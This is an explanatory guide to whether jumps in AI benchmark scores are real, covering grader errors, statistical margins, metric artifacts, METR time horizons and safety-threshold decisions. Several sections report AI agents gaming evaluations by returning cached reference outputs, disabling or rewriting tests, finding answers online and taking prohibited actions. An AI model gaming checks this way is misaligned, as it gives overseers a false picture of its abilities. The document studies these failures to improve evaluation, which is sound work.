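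An outside user on Twitter examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited a fault in the evaluation code. The code tested each kernel by comparing its output with that of a reference program, but it left the reference program's results in the GPU's memory. A kernel could therefore pass by returning those results, and it would run very fast because it computed nothing. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists such empty kernels among the most common ways of cheating on the benchmark.

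Sakana AI confirmed the fault, apologised and promised a revised paper. It also said, in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

The revised work describes a newer system, so its numbers don't directly correct the old ones. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system had an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times after the tasks with known loopholes were excluded. The false results included apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. A single false result of 100 times adds about 0.5 to the average of 200 tasks, so three or four of them could explain the whole difference.

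A real but much smaller gain remained. Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs, and on it their system still beat PyTorch by up to 2.5 times on some operations.

Claims about speed, unlike most benchmark results, can be checked against the physical limits of the hardware. A GPU that can move three terabytes of data per second needs at least a millisecond to read three gigabytes from memory. If a kernel that must read that much is timed at a tenth of a millisecond, either it skipped some of the work or the timing is wrong.

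Deleting a false result without looking for a replacement can be unfair to the system that produced it, which may also have found a legitimate solution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) avoids this in a comparison with Sakana AI's published kernels. For each of 59 problems, it takes the fastest kernel that passed the tests and reviews it for cheating. If that kernel fails the review, it reviews the next-fastest, continuing until one passes or none is left.

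### How often agents pass by shortcuts

Current agents have more opportunities to pass without doing the task, since they can run programs and sometimes search the internet. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its own past evaluations for such cases. It used a language model to flag suspicious runs, and people checked every successful shortcut that it counted. Hamin and Edelman published the results in late 2025:

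| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of all runs that passed this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code for the tests alone | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Crashing the target without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

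These figures are minimums, because the search may have missed cases, and they are averages over several models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five passes that relied on disabled checks or test-specific code came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They raised its score on 498 tasks by one point and didn't affect the other four models' scores.

The 4.8% on CVE-Bench is serious because if shortcuts account for 4.8 points of a model's 20% score, nearly a quarter of its passes are undeserved. The false passes were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loophole, so repairing those tasks would remove most of the error.

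Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis of Cybench tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. Failed attempts don't affect the score, but if an evaluator forgot to restore the tests, scores could jump suddenly for the models that edit them and not for others.

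Other benchmarks have higher rates. On GSO, agents have to make programs run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* found that 18% of attempts, and up to 30% of those by OpenAI's o3, passed GSO's correctness tests by exploiting them. The effect on GSO's headline score is smaller because a solution must also be fast enough to count.

There is some evidence that stronger models use shortcuts more. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered tasks so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. On Cybench, only o3 and the newer GPT-5 found answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. If f rises with capability, part of the gain from one generation of models to the next may be false. But the trend has exceptions,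 such as o4-mini overfitting to the tests of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5 did not.

The problem continued in 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a series of cybersecurity tests used workarounds or prohibited actions. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a security benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 and other new models at first scored very well. A closer review showed that some scores were too high because agents had found information left in their workspace or remembered the original repair.

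Evaluators can more easily measure how much a loophole inflated a score if they close it and run the agents again. When Zhu and colleagues blocked an unintended route to one of CVE-Bench's targets, the agents' success rate fell by 10 points. According to CAISI, Scale AI found that models' performance dropped by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many benchmark answers.

Rerunning the agent on the repaired test is better than just changing the suspicious passes to failures. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by a shortcut, counting those 12 as failures gives a score of 48%. But the agent might have solved some of them properly if the shortcut had not been there, so its score on the repaired test could be anywhere from 48% to 60%, and measuring it requires a new run.

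CAISI counts a run as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the model broke no stated rule. This is the right definition for judging a score, because the score overstates the model's skill by the same amount whether or not the model should have known better.

### Models as graders

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers but seldom accept wrong ones. Model graders usually reject fewer correct answers, but they can be tricked into accepting bad work. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested both kinds. The model graders were more accurate on ordinary answers, but certain patterns in an answer could fool them. A model trained against such a grader learned to exploit this, and its training score rose without a matching improvement in its mathematics.

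f can be low if the grading task is simple enough. Zheng and Hsu's model grader, which only had to compare numbers, accepted none of 81 wrong answers. By the rule of three, zero errors in n cases means the true rate is probably below 3/n, or 3.7% here. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because one person assigned all the human labels and could see the automatic grades at first.

Judging whether code is correct without running it is much harder. Lange and colleagues tuned three model graders to spot different kinds of error in GPU kernels. The graders were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time on sets where half of the kernels were faulty, so guessing would have scored 50%. Each set had only 30 kernels, which gives the 73% a margin of error of about 16 points. Lange and colleagues therefore use the graders only to choose which kernels to test on real hardware. This is a sensible use for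 an inexpensive but unreliable grader, because any faulty kernel it misses still has to pass the hardware test.

Replacing the grading model between two runs changes r and f at the same time as the model under test. Suppose an old model does 60% of its tasks correctly and a new one 62%, and that both graders reject 5% of correct work. The old grader accepts 5% of wrong work and the new one 20%:

| | Old grader | New grader |
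|---|---|---|
| Old model | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| New model | 60.8% | 66.5% |

The new model's latest score is 7.5 points higher than the old model's original score, but the gain is less than two points when the same grader scores both models. A laxer grader also raises weak models' scores more, because they produce more wrong work for it to accept. A model that does 20% of its tasks correctly would gain 12 points from the same change of grader.

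Evaluators can fix this by regrading the saved outputs of both models with both graders to fill in all four cells. If the old grader is no longer available, the new one can still regrade the old outputs. Evaluators should also record the exact version of the grading model, because its provider may update it under the same name. Running the grader on a fixed set of human-marked answers before every evaluation will reveal such an update.

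### Estimating the false acceptance rate

The easiest test is to run agents that can't deserve a good score. One returns nothing, another picks answers or permitted actions at random, and a third returns everything it can find. Each should score close to zero, except where guessing or refusing can legitimately succeed. If the agent that returns nothing scores 38%, the evaluator should publish that number next to the models' scores and, if possible, change the grader so that a refusal earns credit only if it includes the right reason.

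These agents catch only crude faults. The next test is to plant plausible answers that are known to be wrong, such as a good explanation with the wrong result, or a repair that fixes only half of a bug. If the grader accepts 8 of 100, f is about 8% for errors of that kind, with a margin of about five points. Some of the planted answers should contain no work, only a confident statement that the task is complete, because model graders may accept it.

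Planted answers can't show what an agent will discover for itself, so someone has to read a random sample of passes, including the actions that led to each result. Odd patterns are also worth checking, such as a model that succeeds only on the hardest tasks, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a sign of a shortcut. Cases found this way should stay out of the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

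In this invented example, an old and a new model each attempt 1,000 tasks. A reviewer reads 100 passes and 60 failures from each:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 620 | 700 |
| Undeserved passes in the sample | 2 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Estimated undeserved passes in total | 12 | 84 |
| Correct work among sampled failures | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Estimated correct work marked wrong in total | 19 | 15 |
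| Corrected score | 62.7% | 63.1% |

For the new model, the corrected success count is 700 − 84 + 15 = 631. The grader accepted 84 of the other 369 attempts, which were wrong, so f is 84 / 369, or 23%. This is higher than the 12% in the sample because f is a share of all wrong work, while the 12% is a share of passes. For the old model, f is 12 / 373, or 3%. The apparent gain of eight points shrinks to 0.4, give or take about 5.5 points because only samples of the passes and failures were checked. A real gain of a few points is still possible, but a gain of eight is unlikely.

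Relying on planted answers alone could have made the evaluation less accurate. If the grader had accepted 3 of 100 planted answers, the evaluator would have estimated f at 3% for both models. The correction formula would then have given the new model a score of about 71%, eight points above its corrected score in the table.

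## Compare the change with chance variation and with other ways of scoring

The checks so far are for faults that push a score up or down. Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions and a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and changes in an agent's environment as further causes. Once an evaluator has corrected the faults, the next step is to check whether the remaining change is larger than chance would produce.

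### The margin of error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of similar items. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. Take a score of 73% on 41 problems, the size of FrontierMath's private Tier 4 set. The standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 41), or 6.9 points, so the margin is about 14 points either way. The model's success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from 59% to 87%. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems.

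Someone who only wants to know how many of those particular 41 problems the model can solve doesn't need to allow for the choice of problems, but the variation between runs still matters.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this kind of formula usually makes the uncertainty look much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If a model solves all 41 problems, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 91% to 100%. The two methods roughly agree in the middle of the range, where the Wilson interval for 30 correct answers out of 41 is 58% to 84%.

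The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages. Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Items | Standard error, ignoring clusters | Standard error, allowing for clusters | Equivalent number of independent items |
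|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions about 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| MGSM | 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |

The last column can be calculated from the other figures, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. On DROP, ignoring the clusters would make a score look three times as precise as it is.

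### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models took different tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If they answered the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise. In this invented example, an old model gets 70% on 500 items and a new one gets 74%:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 330 | 20 |
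| Old model wrong | 40 | 110 |

Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 2.8 points and a margin of 5.6, so the four-point gain could be chance. But the models got the same result on 440 of the 500 items, so only the other 60 help show which model is better. If the new model gains b items and loses c, the paired standard error is approximately √(b + c) / n. Here that is √60 / 500, or 1.5 points. The interval for the gain then runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the new model is probably better.

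Even with only the two scores, a reader can work out on how many problems the models' results can differ before the gain fails the paired test. On the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.5 solved 12 more of the 290 problems than GPT-5.4. That gain exceeds chance variation only if the two models' results differed on at most 36 problems, for example if GPT-5.5 alone solved 24 and GPT-5.4 alone solved 12.

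Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty from the model's randomness. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the items. Running each item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. An evaluator should average the runs for each item before calculating the standard error, because ten runs of 198 questions don't amount to 1,980 independent questions.

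Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and on a true-or-false test it can triple the variance between items, because a model that gave an answer 60% of the time now gives it every time.

An evaluator can also calculate in advance how small a difference a test can detect. Under Miller's assumptions, a test with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, and one run per item has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 13.2 points. With ten runs per item, it has the same chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. Miller recommends at least 1,000 items for new benchmarks, which is roughly enough to detect a three-point difference if the model's answers have no randomness. With one run per item and the randomness of the previous example, detecting a three-point difference would take about 3,900 items.

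Checking many benchmarks makes a false alarm more likely. If a model hasn't changed and each of 20 independent benchmarks has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who reports only the largest drop therefore needs a stricter threshold, and the simplest is 5% divided by the number of benchmarks. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

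Statistical significance rules out only chance as an explanation. GPT-4's drop in accuracy on the 500 primes was far too large to be chance, but it didn't show that the model had become worse at recognising primes.

### TASTE: are newer models worse at judging research?

On the TASTE benchmark, chance can explain most of the differences between models. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 models tested picked the preferred proposal between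 about 41% and 60% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

Guessing gives 50% on average. With 92 pairs the standard error is 5.2 points, so a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual best and worst scores were almost exactly these.

Fable 5 may still have some skill. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder format where it saw one proposal at a time. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Since it got 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. The researchers and the models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models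 still gave this a lot of weight. A model with such a consistent preference can score below 50% without guessing.

In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* Two scored near chance (50%) and one below it. A fall from Fable 5's 60% to 50% is within the margin of error, because on 92 pairs the difference has a standard error of 7.3 points and a margin of 14. A newer model would have to score below about 46% for the fall to exceed that margin, and below 40% to show that it did worse than guessing.

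The real margins of error are wider because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals. One proposal can appear in up to ten pairs, so misjudging it could lower a model's score by 11 points. Fable 5's 60% was also the highest of 19 results, so it was probably due in part to luck. A paired comparison of two models would add little precision here. If their choices were unrelated, their results would differ on about half of the pairs, and the margin of error would still be 14 points.

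The rerun is therefore weak evidence that models have become worse at judging proposals. It is much stronger evidence that the models scoring near chance are less accurate than the researchers on this test, because a model with a true accuracy of 77% would almost never score near 50% on 92 pairs. A test would need about 385 independent pairs, roughly four times as many as TASTE has, to detect a ten-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

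A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. If the objection is right, a score near chance is weaker evidence of what the models could do with a better setup.

### How a metric can create a jump

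A change can be far larger than chance and still look more sudden than it was because of the way the evaluator scores the work. Suppose a task has 30 steps, all of which must be right, and the model has the same independent chance of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is the per-step rate raised to the power of 30:

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole tasks completed |
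|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

When a model's accuracy per step improves steadily from 90% to 98%, the share of 30-step tasks it completes rises from 4% to 55%. At 80% per step, it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 such tasks, and a reader could conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

The same arithmetic can produce a collapse in accuracy when tasks get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from Apple's 2025 study, a model with a constant 99% chance of getting each move right would solve six disks 53% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks almost never. A sharp drop at eight disks therefore doesn't show that the model reasons differently, or stops reasoning, at that size.

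Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A year earlier, Jason Wei and colleagues had described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which seem to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, accuracy stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many symbols had to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities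 occurred under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. The researchers also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with similar all-or-nothing rules.

### The replies

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact answers are often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a close answer like 37 doesn't help much. Similarly, a user who needs a 30-step job done gets little from a model that does 27 steps correctly but can't identify which three are wrong. For that user, the rise from 4% to 55% is a large, real change in what the model can do.

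This reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't refute most of Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which is about whether the improvement was abrupt and unpredictable. An evaluator who had tracked the per-step rate could have predicted the jump. The model really does complete more tasks, but the impression that nothing had improved before is an artifact of the evaluation.

Other evidence suggests that some thresholds are real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On tasks including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. The same pattern appeared under metrics that give partial credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Olsson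 and colleagues (2022) found that small language models abruptly get better at using earlier text to predict later text during a short phase early in training. This change is visible in the loss, which is a smooth measure, but it happens during the training of one model, not between models of different sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real thresholds are impossible. The disagreement is mostly about how common they are. An evaluator trying to explain a particular jump can often test whether the scoring caused it by rescoring the saved outputs with partial credit. If the partial-credit score also jumps, the model probably changed abruptly. If it rises slowly, the all-or-nothing rule made the change look sudden. The arithmetic above is only a rough guide to the expected size of the effect, because real errors are not independent and many agents notice and repair some of their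 own mistakes.

The choice of metric still affects claims about the pace of progress. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses eight AI research tasks to test how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from them. (It is unrelated to the pairs of proposals in TASTE.) A model that matches the best human expert with half the computing for experiments gets a compute multiplier of 2. By that measure, the best models' ability doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Measured by final performance on the same tasks, their ability doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

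One possible reason is that extra experiments bring smaller and smaller gains. If an expert needs half the computing budget to gain the last few points, a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's result with half the computing. Neither measure is wrong, but the multiplier is more relevant to forecasts of how much computing AI research will need. Someone who quotes only the 3-month figure should mention that the other measure shows no break.

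### METR's time horizon

Small gains in reliability per step also add up to larger gains in the length of task a model can complete. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has an even chance of getting through about 7 steps without an error. At 98%, it has an even chance of getting through about 34. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks progress with a measure of this kind. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it.

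METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is close to h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. With those values, the curve gives a success rate of 98% for one-minute tasks, 80% for tasks of about 70 minutes, 50% for 12-hour tasks and 40% for 24-hour tasks.

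A success rate of 50% can be an average over tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it never solves. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks near that length, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

### The correction of March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software penalised large values of β when fitting the curve, a technique called regularisation. METR found that this was a mistake because it made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than h, so the data determine the left side of the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The mistake therefore raised the horizons of strong models. It tended to lower those of weak models for the opposite reason, which exaggerated the progress from weak models to strong ones.

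Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower an estimate of 15 hours to 12, even though the model had done the same work. A reader who compared one model's uncorrected estimate with its successor's corrected estimate could have missed a real improvement.

After finding this mistake, METR tested how much other choices matter, using Opus 4.6 as the main example because it then had the longest horizon:

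| Choice | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected model, all tasks | 11h 59m |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9h |
| The same slope β for every model | about 8h 20m |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7h 38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5h 20m |

(METR's figures imply the 8 hours and 20 minutes, though it doesn't state that number in its text.)

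The second row is strange because better results on short tasks lower the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. When Opus 4.6 failed a few, the software flattened the whole curve to fit those failures, which moved the 50% point toward longer tasks. Giving the model credit for those tasks made the curve steeper and the 50% horizon shorter. The 80% horizon moved in the expected direction and almost doubled, to more than two hours.

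Giving every model the same slope also shortens the horizon. This version is worth taking seriously because it made the best predictions when METR tested each method by leaving out a family of similar tasks and predicting the model's results on it.

Removing the public tasks cut the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%. For most other models the change was within 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the effect came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the agent has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of these, where its predecessor Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50%. METR thinks the high scores were legitimate, although a drop this large could mean that the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them, METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks, and Opus 4.6 was good at other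 optimisation tasks too. The more likely explanation for the drop is that a handful of tasks can move the horizon by several hours.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their lengths, which makes the best models' horizons too long. To correct for this, METR adds noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It stresses that the method is rough and that the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

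METR concludes that most of the reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50% horizons but stay within its published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and calls human working time a very imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. In separate work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone.

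Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but the models attempt largely the same tasks, so a task set that happens to suit AI agents tends to lengthen every model's horizon. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly in a paired comparison. Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench are an exception, because those tasks favoured it in particular.

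On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so above that level the estimate depends heavily on the assumed slope, β. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is 32 hours if β is 1 and about 81 hours if β is 0.6. An estimate in this range is evidence that a model can do very long tasks, but a change from 30 hours to 80 could come from a different slope alone.

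## Decide what to do when a safety measure depends on the score

A developer deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards often can't wait until every check is complete, as someone choosing a model to buy can, and has to act on a score that could still be wrong. Auditing a benchmark can take weeks, and staff may already be using the model inside the company.

### How a score becomes a safety decision

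Developers describe capability thresholds in words and use test scores to judge whether a model fits the description. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. OpenAI links many of its tests to these levels by setting an "indicative threshold" for the score. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives one for TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. The threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score in a group of 12 experts. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the questions it refused to answer. Both scores are above the threshold, so the adjustment doesn't change the result, but it would have if the threshold had been 55%.

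Some thresholds are little more than informed guesses. One test measures how well a model predicts the effect of mutations on a protein's function, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it calls setting a threshold for this test "difficult".

A fault in the test can move a score a long way towards such a threshold. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidates bound to a target. Exactly one always did. The test was meant to hide this from the model, but some trial versions inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". With that information, a model can pick the right answer 20% of the time by guessing, and the indicative threshold was 30%.

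If an artifact lowers a score, a developer can miss a real danger and release a model without the protection it needs. An artifact that raises a score can lead to safeguards against a danger that doesn't exist. Those safeguards delay useful work and can lock out legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems. When it withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

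### When to act before the checks are complete

Let q be the probability that the change is real and large enough to take the model over the threshold. Let C be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, and L the loss from a danger that the developer missed, over and above what the precaution would have cost. Acting now wastes (1 − q) × C on average, and waiting loses q × L. Acting is therefore better if

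q > C / (L + C)

The answer depends on the measure as well as on the danger. Here are two measures that an imaginary developer might consider after a surprising score:

| Measure | C | L | Act if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit risky features to vetted users for two weeks | $5 million | $95 million | 5% |
| Hold the model back for six months | $400 million | $1.2 billion | 25% |

If the developer puts q at 15%, it should limit the risky features now but not hold the model back. On average, limiting them would waste $4.25 million (0.85 × 5), while doing nothing would lose $14.25 million (0.15 × 95). Holding the model back would waste $340 million on average to prevent an expected loss of $180 million.

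L should include only the harm that the measure would prevent while in force, multiplied by the chance that someone would cause it. Nobody can estimate this precisely, but a rough figure is often enough. If L is between 100 and 1,000 times C, the cut-off is between 0.1% and 1%, and q should nearly always be higher than that after an unexplained jump on a reasonable test.

A large enough guess at L will justify any precaution, which is a weakness of the rule when L is speculative. This matters less for measures that have a low C and that the developer can reverse, because they are worth taking under a wide range of guesses. C should also include harms that don't appear in a budget, such as frequent false alarms making staff and customers less willing to accept the next precaution.

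Each completed check changes q. Suppose the developer starts with q at 50% and reruns both models under matched settings. It expects a real gain to remain after the rerun 90% of the time, and an artifact to remain 20% of the time. If the gain remains, q rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the gain disappears, q falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. The gain is then probably an artifact, but q is still above the 5% cut-off, so the limit on risky features should stay until another check brings q below it.

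Developers already act on incomplete evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of removing hazardous biology from training data, quotes two examples. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry.

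### GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating

In August 2026, while still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. By the time it published the report, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later and at first limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

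The August decision fits the rule above. One of OpenAI's threat scenarios is an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. Suppose, using invented figures, that missing the danger would have meant a one-in-five chance of a $5 billion loss, and that a needless delay would have cost $100 million. L is then $1 billion, and the cut-off is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. Someone who has seen strong preliminary results and can't rule out a dangerous ability is unlikely to put q below 9%.

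OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also rates a model Critical if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

The evidence came from several places:

| Test | Astra | Sol | Main weakness |
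|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known vulnerabilities | 100% | | Astra may have memorised some of them |
| The same test with 20 recent vulnerabilities | 39.0% | 5.5% or 11.5% | Few items, and a dispute about settings |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets like OpenAI's internal systems | 10 solved | 1 solved | Few items |
| OpenAI experts' tests on a browser and an operating system | Both compromised | | Only two targets |
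| FrontierCyber, 226 tasks on real products | 86 solved | 34 solved | No success against fully hardened targets |
| CyScenarioBench, ten long attacks | 59% | 27% | Few scenarios |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest evidence in the table. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that to succeed. OpenAI therefore built the version with vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. (Sol has two scores on it because of the revised launch figures.)

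The two tests count success differently, so the drop from 100% to 39% isn't necessarily the effect of memorisation. ExploitBench gives a model five attempts at each vulnerability and full credit if any attempt runs the attacker's code. The 39.0% must be an average over repeated runs, because 39% of 20 isn't a whole number. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on each attempt at every vulnerability, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.61⁵). As on SRE-Bench, the real figure would be lower, but the difference in counting could still explain much of the gap.

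OpenAI also changed how it scored two of its cyber benchmarks after publishing Sol's system card. It adjusted the ExploitBench metric, which raised scores slightly. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities in browser code, it replaced a grader that often could not correctly identify the cause of a crash. A reader who compares Astra's scores with those in Sol's original card would count the effects of both changes as progress by the model.

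FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench come from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. Chance can't explain the 23-point gain on FrontierCyber. Even if the two models had solved no tasks in common, the paired standard error would be √120 / 226, or 4.8 points. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra scored 52% and Sol 51% on tasks about evading detection, which is evidence against a general fault in the tests. A more generous grader or time limit would probably have raised Astra's score on those tasks too.

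Irregular's difficulty labels are less informative, because the models did not always solve fewer of the tasks labeled as harder. Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks and 17% of the Hard ones, and Astra solved 30% of the Medium tasks and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite tasks.

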